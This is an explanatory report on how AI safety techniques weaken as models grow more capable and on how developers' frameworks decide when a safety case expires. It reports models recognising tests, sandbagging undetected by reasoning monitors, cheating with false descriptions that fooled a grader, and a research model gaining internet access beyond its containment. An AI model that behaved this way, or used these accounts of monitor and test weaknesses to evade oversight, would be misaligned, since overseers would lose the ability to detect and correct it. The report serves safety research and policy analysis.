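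Other developers have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, but still legible. After adjusting for length, it finds the model no more able to control its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic reported a slight increase in Claude Mythos 5.1's control over its reasoning. Astra may be an outlier, or the first model to change this much. The differences suggest that monitorability depends on how each company trains its models as well as on how capable the models are.

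A design change could remove the written reasoning. Some research models already reason in internal numbers without turning them into words. Davies and Bearman found no confirmed case of a leading model working this way, but they point out that companies have a competitive reason to try it, because it could make models faster and more capable.

Several replacements are possible, but none is ready. OpenAI is researching monitors that read the network's internal activity and ways to get models to confess. Guan and colleagues improved monitoring by asking the model follow-up questions and reading its reasoning about those too. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* also considers changes to training that would keep the text readable. A monitor can always check the model's actions instead, which works well for obviously destructive acts but badly for subtle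 ones, such as deliberately doing poor work. OpenAI expects that a few more declines like Astra's would make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour, and it is unsure whether its research will prevent this.

In the meantime, developers can at least track the decline. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses an ordinary language model to grade a chain of thought for legibility (roughly, whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (roughly, whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer). Davies and Bearman want every leading developer to publish five measurements, one for each of their conditions. No developer publishes all five, but each has been reported by at least one.

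### Behavioural testing

Testers check whether a model will misbehave by giving it opportunities and counting how often it does. They might leave a password where an honest agent would ignore it, or set a programming task that the model can complete only by cheating. They then infer the rate of misbehavior in real use from the rate in the test, which assumes that the model acts the same way in both.

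The capability that breaks behavioural testing is evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, combined with a tendency to act on it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations, recognises half of all tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 5%. If a later version recognises 99% of tests, they will measure 0.1% and may conclude that the model has become fifty times safer, even though it still misbehaves in 10% of real situations.

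Models have at least part of the ability to recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance for every model. This shows that the information is present in the models, but not that they use it. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models are better at detecting tests and that the relationship follows a power law, so each doubling of a model's size multiplies the measured ability by about the same factor. This pattern can hold only over a limited range, because a model cannot recognise more than 100% of its tests.

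The newest models give higher rates than their predecessors, on several measures that are not comparable with one another.

| What testers counted | Newer model | Earlier model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning that mentions being tested, in tests for deception | GPT-6 Astra, 41.1% | GPT-5.5, 27.7% | OpenAI |
| Signs of awareness in reasoning, in simulated coding work | GPT-6 Astra, 9.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.8% | OpenAI |
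| Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice, in behavioural audits | Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% | Claude Opus 5.5, 36% | cheema |

The deception figures come from Apollo Research, which specialises in testing for deception. The rate was 50.6% at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Anthropic had likewise reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 was significantly more likely than earlier models to mention that it was being tested.

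A high rate does not show how much evaluation awareness matters. cheema (2026) makes this criticism of the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Read literally, the figure means that in 43% of the audits, the model's belief that it was in a test affected something it did. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

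Recognising a test could make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. UK AISI found that Astra carried out attacks in a simulated security exercise while often considering in its reasoning that the exercise might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test exaggerates the danger. OpenAI also describes models that recognise a test but may misjudge what the testers want, for example by concluding that they should obey every instruction when the test rewards refusing a dangerous one.

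Some early evidence suggests that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models at the start of a task that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs without this sentence and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. Four days earlier, peralice had published a post about models that often keep cheating even when the test is obvious. The new result covers a single test environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate close to zero in most of peralice's other traps, yet cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader. This fits the pattern in the example above, where the test result improves more than the behaviour does.

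Testers can sometimes estimate how much of the difference between two models' results could be explained by awareness of being tested. In one of Apollo's tests, Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Astra behaved exactly like Sol whenever it failed to notice the test, it would have to notice more than 99% of the time to produce that result, but it mentioned being tested in roughly half of Apollo's samples. So either Astra is more honest in this situation, or it often recognised the test without writing that down. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

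A model may recognize a test without saying so. This technique therefore relies partly on chain-of-thought monitoring, because testers mostly learn whether a model is aware of a test by reading its reasoning. If models write out less of their reasoning, the measured rate of awareness could fall while the real rate rises. Anthropic avoids this problem by reading models' internal activity, but that method is less mature.

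More realistic tests are the obvious replacement. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to coding agents and had Astra and Sol each continue them in a simulated workspace. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol when OpenAI left out cases in which either model showed signs of knowing it was being tested. OpenAI also asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones, and it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulation is good, but a careful model could still notice differences.

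Developers could also train for what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. A model's awareness of being tested would then be harmless. It is hard to check whether this training worked, because the check is also a test. Observing models in real use avoids this difficulty but reveals problems only after they have begun. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

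### Inability arguments

An inability argument is the simplest kind of safety case because it doesn't require a model to be honest or well behaved. Testers choose tasks that are easier than causing the harm they fear but need some of the same skills. If the model fails these tasks, it probably can't cause the harm. Passing them doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because it might still lack some other skill that the harm requires.

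Tests meant to rule out a danger have to be hard enough that a harmless model still fails them, and they have to draw out everything the model can do. As models improve, their scores approach the maximum, and testers call the test *saturated*. A saturated test can no longer rule out a danger or show how much more capable the next model is.

OpenAI's tests of whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat are an example of a safety technique that depends on limits in what models can do. Each of the four tests has an indicative threshold based on the scores of human experts. Models often refuse such questions, so OpenAI also calculates a cautious score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

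| Test of laboratory knowledge | Threshold | Astra, counting refusals as correct | OpenAI's plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 63.11% | Keep |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 45.37% | Keep |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 90.00% | May retire, possibly saturated |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 63.46% | May retire, possibly saturated |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treats it as able to help a novice and relies on safeguards. This is a precaution, because high scores do not prove that the model would be useful in a real laboratory. The conclusion also depends heavily on how OpenAI counts refusals. Without the adjustment for refusals, Astra scored 63.33% on the tacit-knowledge test, well below the threshold, and someone who looked only at that score would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

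An inability argument still supports the claim that Astra falls short of OpenAI's next level, which involves helping an expert create a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI is retiring two of the three tests it used for this argument before and has added three based on unpublished experiments. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four current tests. The thresholds are less certain than the scores, because OpenAI says they are difficult to set and bases the new ones partly on a survey of 14 experts.

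One of the retired tests shows that a low score can also mislead. Models had to predict which proteins would bind to a target, and the threshold was 30%. Sol scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%, which would be strong evidence of inability if the test measured only knowledge of biology. When OpenAI read the transcripts, however, it found that some unfinished versions of the model had picked up an unintended clue from the test software. OpenAI therefore stopped trusting the test, even though no model had come near the threshold.

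In cybersecurity, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. OpenAI retired two of its older tests because they were saturated and adopted four public benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra immediately scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried, so the replacement was saturated from the start. OpenAI suspects the score is inflated because the flaws were old enough for Astra to have learned about them in training, so it built another version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than Sol on that version, and OpenAI placed it at the highest level of cyber capability in its framework.

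The other half of the assumption, that tests draw out a model's full ability, is also in doubt, because a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes did this to avoid having its capabilities removed, when that helped it reach a long-term goal. OpenAI tested whether it could detect sandbagging in Astra by telling the model to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous topics. Astra lowered its accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. On a set of programming tasks, the monitor caught none. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring, which also covers the model's actions, caught about 2% of the programming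 cases. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Astra's scores may still be accurate. It underperformed because OpenAI told it to, and there is no sign that it did so in the tests of dangerous ability. But the monitor used to give testers some added assurance that a low score was real, since a model that failed on purpose would probably have revealed this in its reasoning. Testers could check for this in Sol, but they have to rely much more on the assumption that Astra does not want to deceive them. Inability arguments were supposed to avoid this kind of assumption.

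Developers can extend an inability argument with harder tests or with studies of whether access to a model helps people accomplish more in a real laboratory. When the argument fails completely, a developer has to argue instead that safeguards will stop misuse and that the model will not choose to cause harm. The evidence for those claims comes largely from behavioural tests and monitoring. Once a test of ability is saturated, developers therefore rely more on these two techniques, even though both are getting weaker.

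### Human feedback and weaker judges

Much of what makes a chatbot helpful and polite comes from people's judgments. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that this second model rates highly. The method requires people to recognise a bad answer, though they don't have to write a good one.

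Training a model on a judge's approval fails when the model can produce bad work that looks good to the judge. The model doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training rewards whatever the judge approves of. If the judge misses one kind of error, answers with that error earn the same reward as correct ones. If the error also makes an answer look more impressive, training will encourage it.

Researchers hope to supervise models that are more capable than their judges, a goal known as *scalable oversight*. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures how well this works by treating it as a game between a weaker supervisor and a stronger model. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard system, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

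General ability does not translate directly into skill at supervision. In Engels's model, a player's skill at a game stays flat while the player is too weak to play it, rises with general ability, and flattens again once the player has mastered the game. If a supervisor and a much stronger model have both mastered arithmetic, for example, the gap in their general ability hardly matters when the supervisor checks the model's sums. The gap matters most for tasks that the stronger model has mastered and the supervisor has not.

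Engels also studies supervision in stages. A trusted model supervises one that is slightly stronger, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next. Smaller steps make each stage safer, but there are more stages that could fail. Four stages with a 90% chance of success each have only a 66% chance of all succeeding. Engels calculates the best number of stages, and with a general gap of 400 points he gets these success rates:

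| Game | Chance that supervision succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The last two are barely better than the 9% an ordinary player would expect against an opponent 400 points stronger. The comparison is rough, because here the points measure general ability and not skill at the game. Debate did much better, so how people organise supervision can matter as much as the gap. Debate still failed nearly half the time, and Engels found that success rates fall further against stronger systems. These results come from games with models from 2025 or earlier, and they are better evidence of how success declines as the gap grows than of how often supervision fails in practice.

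More encouragingly, Guan and colleagues later reported that a weak monitor became better at judging a strong model when it used more computing power to think. The extra thinking helped more when the monitor could read the strong model's reasoning. More thinking can thus close part of the gap between a weak monitor and a strong model, but the best results depend on written reasoning, which Astra produces less of.

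Judges have already started to struggle with real work. An automatic grader correctly marked runs by Fable 5.2 as cheating, but the model's false descriptions of its solutions were so convincing that the grader seemed wrong until peralice inspected the runs more closely. A person reading quickly would have approved the solutions. Automatic judges have limits too. OpenAI retired a test of DNA design scored by a specialised program, partly because it would become hard to tell whether a model had learned more biology or had only learned to copy the program's mistakes.

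A developer can replace the judge with a direct check when an experiment or a mathematical proof can settle the question. A computer can verify a formal proof regardless of how capable its author was, and OpenAI wants to base more of its biology tests on laboratory measurements. No such check exists for political advice, a long-term business plan or a proposal for making AI safer. The main candidates for evaluating these are debate and AI assistance for human judges, but neither has a measured success rate that would be acceptable in a safety case for a dangerous model.

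### Sudden failure and gradual decline

As models improve, people mostly lose the ability to judge their answers gradually, one subject at a time. People can still spot a bad recipe after they have lost the ability to spot a subtle flaw in a large program. The danger is that nobody notices this loss, because people who cannot recognise a bad answer cannot count how many they have accepted.

Chain-of-thought monitoring also becomes less effective gradually as models learn to do more without writing, and a monitor that catches 80% of harmful plans is still worth running. Monitoring would fail suddenly only if a developer adopted a design that reasons without text. But an inability argument fails as soon as a model's score crosses the threshold, even if the score has risen slowly for years. Developers can often see this coming, unless the model does badly on purpose or its score jumps from low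 to perfect.

Behavioural testing gives the least reliable warning. Awareness has been rising for some time, but if peralice's result holds up, awareness began to affect cheating between one version of Fable and the next. Testers who looked only at the rate of misbehaviour would have seen an improvement.

Even a gradual decline can look sudden to the public, because people outside a company see only the models it releases. Silent reasoning in mathematics improved more than eightfold between Sol and Astra. A monitor with a comfortable margin on one model may have none on the next, so a developer who wants a warning has to take measurements during training as well as before release.

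Several techniques can also become less reliable at once if a model's reasoning stops being informative. Testers read that reasoning to find out whether the model has recognised a test or is underperforming on purpose, and weaker judges do better when they can read it. NIST chose SLH-DSA as a backup because it rests on different mathematics from ML-DSA, but AI developers do not yet have a comparable set of independent methods.

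| Technique | Assumption | Breaking capability | Recent measurement | Possible replacement | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Hard tasks need written reasoning that stays readable and informative | Planning serious harm without revealing it in text | Astra solves 30.9-minute maths problems without writing, against 3.6 minutes for Sol | Monitors of internal activity, confessions, monitoring of actions | Gradually, or suddenly if the design changes |
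| Behavioural testing | The model acts in tests as it does in use | Recognising tests and acting on it | Awareness shaped a choice in 43% of audits of Mythos 5.2 | Realistic simulations, training for consistent behaviour, observation in use | Awareness rises gradually, but its effect can appear suddenly |
| Inability arguments | Tests are hard enough and draw out full ability | Doing the dangerous task, or hiding the ability to do it | Astra passed three of four thresholds for helping a novice with biological threats and scored 100% on ExploitBench | Harder tests, then arguments based on safeguards | Suddenly, when a score crosses the threshold |
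| Human feedback and weaker judges | The judge can recognise a bad answer | Producing bad work that the judge approves | Supervision succeeded 9.4% to 51.7% of the time at a gap of 400 Elo points | Direct checks where possible, debate, AI assistance for judges | Gradually, at different times in different subjects |

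## What AI developers commit to when a safety argument stops holding

NIST has published a date for disallowing RSA, but no AI developer appears to have published a comparable date for withdrawing an AI safety technique. Developers have instead named capability levels at which their safety arguments have to change, and some have also promised to review those arguments periodically. Google DeepMind came closest to announcing the end of a particular technique when it described the kind of model for which monitoring written reasoning would no longer be enough.

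### How a safety case can expire

A developer can write an *expiry condition* into a safety case, naming a finding that would end the argument's validity.

Suppose a developer argues that its monitor will catch any plan for serious sabotage, because the model must write out its reasoning to solve problems that take a person more than ten minutes. The developer could add that the argument lapses if a test shows the model solving longer problems without written reasoning. On UK AISI's measurements, the argument would have held for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.6 minutes, and lapsed for GPT-6 Astra, at 30.9 minutes. The ten-minute limit is hypothetical, and a real one would be hard to choose, but a written limit would prevent the developer from quietly reusing Sol's argument for Astra.

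In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds: the model cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. They expected developers to need the later kinds as models became more capable. They also recommended that regulators keep monitoring a safety case after approving it, and quickly revoke permission to deploy if new evidence undermined it. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (December 2024), Carmen Cârlan and colleagues suggested attaching measurable indicators to the claims in a case, so that a change in an indicator would prompt a review of every claim that depends on it.

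Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) examined several ways the model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, it estimated how much reassurance came from the model's capabilities, from its goals and tendencies, from Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, and from other factors. This breakdown helps in judging a later model, because any reassurance that came from limited capabilities has to be re-examined first.

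In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes them harder to write than safety cases for aircraft or nuclear plants.

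### Anthropic's thresholds and reviews

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks. It has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned models in positions of trust, and one models that can automate research. For each, Anthropic describes its own plans and makes a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry.

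The threshold for misaligned models comes with something close to an expiry condition. It applies once a company relies heavily on its models and gives them access to sensitive systems, and once the models could plausibly sabotage that company's work. Anthropic recommends that the developer then make a strong argument that they will not do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. At first, this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As "risk becomes harder to rule out", the developer will probably need some combination of four things:

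- restrictions and code review that limit the opportunities for sabotage
- tests showing that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which usually means sabotage that nobody notices
- monitoring of what models do inside the company
- evidence that models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate people

Anthropic has therefore said that a simple inability argument will stop being enough. It gives no measurement for when that happens, so outsiders cannot check whether it already has. The second item on the list is another inability argument, and the last two depend partly on chain-of-thought monitoring and behavioural tests, which have become less reliable on some recent models. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the recommendation but does not guarantee it, because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

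The threshold for automated research is more precise. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider it crossed if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if a year of ordinary progress were equivalent to a 9-fold increase in computing power, a year at double speed would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

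At that level of capability, Anthropic recommends a much higher standard of proof. AI systems might have done much of the research behind a safety assessment and might also be good at hiding things, so developers should consider that key evidence could have been manipulated. This recommendation gives developers advance warning that a class of evidence will lose value at a stated capability level.

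Anthropic also reviews its arguments on a schedule. It publishes a *risk report* every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. If it decides between reports that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It must also publish an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model to the public. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered models up to 15 July and came out on 14 August, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027. Anthropic has to renew its argument by then, though it may reach the same conclusion.

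### What the August report rested on

Anthropic's August report based its case against catastrophic misalignment on eight main claims. The first was that Anthropic's models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview had assessed several relevant abilities separately, including opaque reasoning and secret keeping. Other claims in the August report concerned the expected harm from known misalignment, the chance of undetected serious misalignment, and the safeguards that would limit the damage.

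Anthropic listed ways this argument could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believed, their capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and evaluation awareness might be more common than it appeared. Any of these would undermine the argument, but listing them does not commit Anthropic to act at a particular test result.

The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists changes since February besides the rise in the misalignment rating to "low". Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but was less confident in it because its best task-based tests had saturated. It also discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and retroactively revised its earlier risk assessment.

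The classifier gap is a problem for any scheme of expiry conditions. A fault in a safeguard had made part of the safety argument false for almost a year. Neither a capability threshold nor a retirement date would have caught the fault, and someone could have found it only by checking whether the safeguard worked.

### METR's reviews

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. On 20 October, it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assesses that section of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate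 for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Their agreement therefore has an unwritten expiry condition. If a later model has much stronger covert capabilities, the main reason for calling the risk low no longer holds, and someone has to show that the safeguards or the model's intentions are good enough to support that conclusion instead. The conclusion covers models as of July and does not automatically extend to later ones such as Claude Mythos 5.2.

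Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. That is a serious problem for a system based on conditions, because a condition works only if someone notices when a model has met it. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly lightweight and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

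METR had more access when it examined automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two groups of experts with extensive evidence could therefore disagree about whether a model had reached a threshold months earlier, whereas nobody needs to interpret evidence to know whether a date has passed.

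The public cannot easily settle the disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it, so publishing everything might not have produced agreement.

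External review has had some practical effect. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Anthropic's July policy requires an outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions. For less capable models, Anthropic is working towards regular reviews but has not promised one for every report.

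### Google DeepMind's condition on monitoring

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *critical capability levels*, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In February 2025 DeepMind added two levels for *instrumental reasoning*, which here means working out how to get around human control in pursuit of a goal. The relevant abilities are a model's situational awareness, such as knowing how people supervise it, and its stealth, such as evading basic oversight.

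At the first level, a model has enough of both abilities that DeepMind could not rule out that it would undermine human control if no protection were added. DeepMind proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, DeepMind could not rule this out even with the monitor, so other protections would be needed. DeepMind was still researching what those might be.

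This is the clearest expiry condition in any of the three companies' frameworks, because it specifies a technique and the capability that would make it insufficient. The condition is also at least partly measurable, since DeepMind researchers published 16 tests of stealth and situational awareness in 2025. But a developer whose model reached DeepMind's second level that year would have known that its monitor was inadequate without having a finished replacement. NIST, by contrast, set its dates for retiring RSA after cryptographers had produced ML-KEM.

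DeepMind's original 2024 framework had no levels for misalignment, so this part became stricter. In September 2025 DeepMind also extended its safety case reviews, which had concentrated on public releases, to large internal deployments of models that had reached its levels for AI research. A model could do harm inside a company before it is released.

### OpenAI's levels and stages

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. When a model reaches High in an area such as biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing it. At Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) classifies Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model at that level. OpenAI concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit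 them without a person guiding each step.

These thresholds determine when an inability argument no longer holds, as has happened for Astra in cybersecurity. No equivalent threshold exists for the techniques those safeguards depend on. OpenAI has not tied its warning about further declines in monitorability to a number or a required response.

OpenAI describes a second set of checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. During research, OpenAI contains the model in an isolated environment, and its strongest models continually test that containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A review at each stage is more flexible than a capability threshold, because reviewers can respond to a problem nobody thought to measure.

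The same document describes a real case of a safety argument failing. A research model gained limited internet access, so OpenAI could no longer assume that its containment worked. It paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, then resumed frontier training with no live internet access. This incident, rather than a scheduled date or capability score, caused the pause.

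On 30 November OpenAI proposed that developers adopt a shared set of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants the first check to be how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass. Such a rule would protect monitoring by holding back models that people cannot monitor.

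OpenAI has loosened some of its commitments. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, it said it would run its evaluations each time the effective computing power behind a model doubled. In the April 2025 version, it dropped persuasion as a tracked category and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly.

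### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For each of their most powerful models, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety and security report that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable.

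The Code sets a general condition for when that explanation expires. A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Possible causes include further training that makes the model more capable, new ways of using the model, a serious incident, and new research that casts doubt on the original tests. If the developer causes the change deliberately, for example by releasing an upgrade, it must finish the new report before the upgrade reaches the market.

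For its most capable models, a signatory must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. These exceptions make sense for reducing paperwork, but the first does not account for new evidence about an unchanged model. Outside researchers might discover that the model was recognising its tests all along, and the developer would then have to rely on the general condition.

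One provision of the Code resembles NIST's advance notice more closely. Signatories divide risks into tiers and must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of years or a probability distribution, and signatories must explain their assumptions. The estimate does not retire any safety technique, but a developer could use it to judge how long it has to prepare a replacement.

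| Policy | What ends or reopens the argument | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Crossing a threshold, or risk becoming "harder to rule out"; a new report every three to six months | Capability and review |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Ability to undermine control even when a monitor reads the model's reasoning | Capability |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Reaching the High or Critical threshold | Capability |
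| OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* | Moving from research to staff use, or to release | Review |
| EU Code of Practice | Grounds to believe the justification no longer holds; usually six months for the most capable models | Event and review |

### Why developers prefer conditions to dates

Developers set target dates for some safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a target of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method of finding *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bounty programme. Anthropic finished it on 6 October 2026. But this was a deadline for building something, so Anthropic could have moved or missed it without leaving a failed technique in use.

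A date for withdrawing a safety technique is harder to set because models change unevenly. If a developer had promised in January 2026 to stop relying on chain-of-thought monitoring at the end of 2027, that date would have been too late for any task Astra can already do without writing out its reasoning. It might also have been too early for Google DeepMind, which still finds the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon legible. Withdrawing a useful monitor when nothing better is ready has its own risks.

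Anthropic makes a broader version of this argument in its policy. It writes that AI is developing too fast for it to give highly specific details in advance about which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will be enough. Its first policy, from 2023, was more specific and required a margin equivalent to six times the computing power between a tested model and the next danger level. Anthropic removed that number in 2024 because the science of testing was too immature to support it.

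Fixed intervals also caused trouble. Anthropic admits on its page of policy updates that it finished one round of tests three days after the three-month limit, and says the delay improved the tests' quality. It then extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. This is a reasonable defence of flexibility, but the delay was visible only because the policy set a specific limit. Nobody could tell whether a developer was late in keeping a promise to act when risk becomes "harder to rule out".

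### Who can rewrite the conditions

A developer that writes its own conditions can also change them. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The chief executive and another senior official propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. Anthropic has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, which may be the first day outsiders see it. NIST, by contrast, published its draft schedule almost two years before the final one and invited comments.

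The largest change concerned what Anthropic does when protections are not ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organization GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for all AI developers, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.

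Anthropic once promised to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. It dropped this promise in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat groups. This change was less noticed but matters more for advance notice, because without the promise a developer can reach a new level of capability before anyone has agreed how to recognise it.

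Anthropic has changed some safety standards shortly before applying them, which can look suspicious. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders against whom its next security standard had to protect, and eight days later it activated that standard for Claude Opus 4. On 8 July 2026 it revised its automated-research threshold so that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count as crossing it, however much AI had contributed. Its next risk report covered models as of 15 July. Anthropic explained that the threat behind the security standard involved jailbreaks more than theft, and that the research threshold was meant to capture runaway acceleration. Those explanations may be right, but Anthropic cannot expect outsiders to take the results on trust when it changed the tests so recently.

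Other changes went the opposite way. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it committed to disclosing every redaction. It has also acted before its conditions required it to. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it would pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

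A published date would not fully solve the problem, since NIST has moved most of its own dates. But outsiders can see when a published date moves and ask why. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them some of the same ability with AI safety frameworks. It requires large developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. Developers can still loosen a condition, but they must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

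Anthropic writes in its policy that the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators with access inside the companies, along with limits on the speed of AI development. Until such a law exists in the United States, the developer usually decides what would invalidate its safety argument and whether that has happened.

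## Whether quantum computing is easier to forecast than AI

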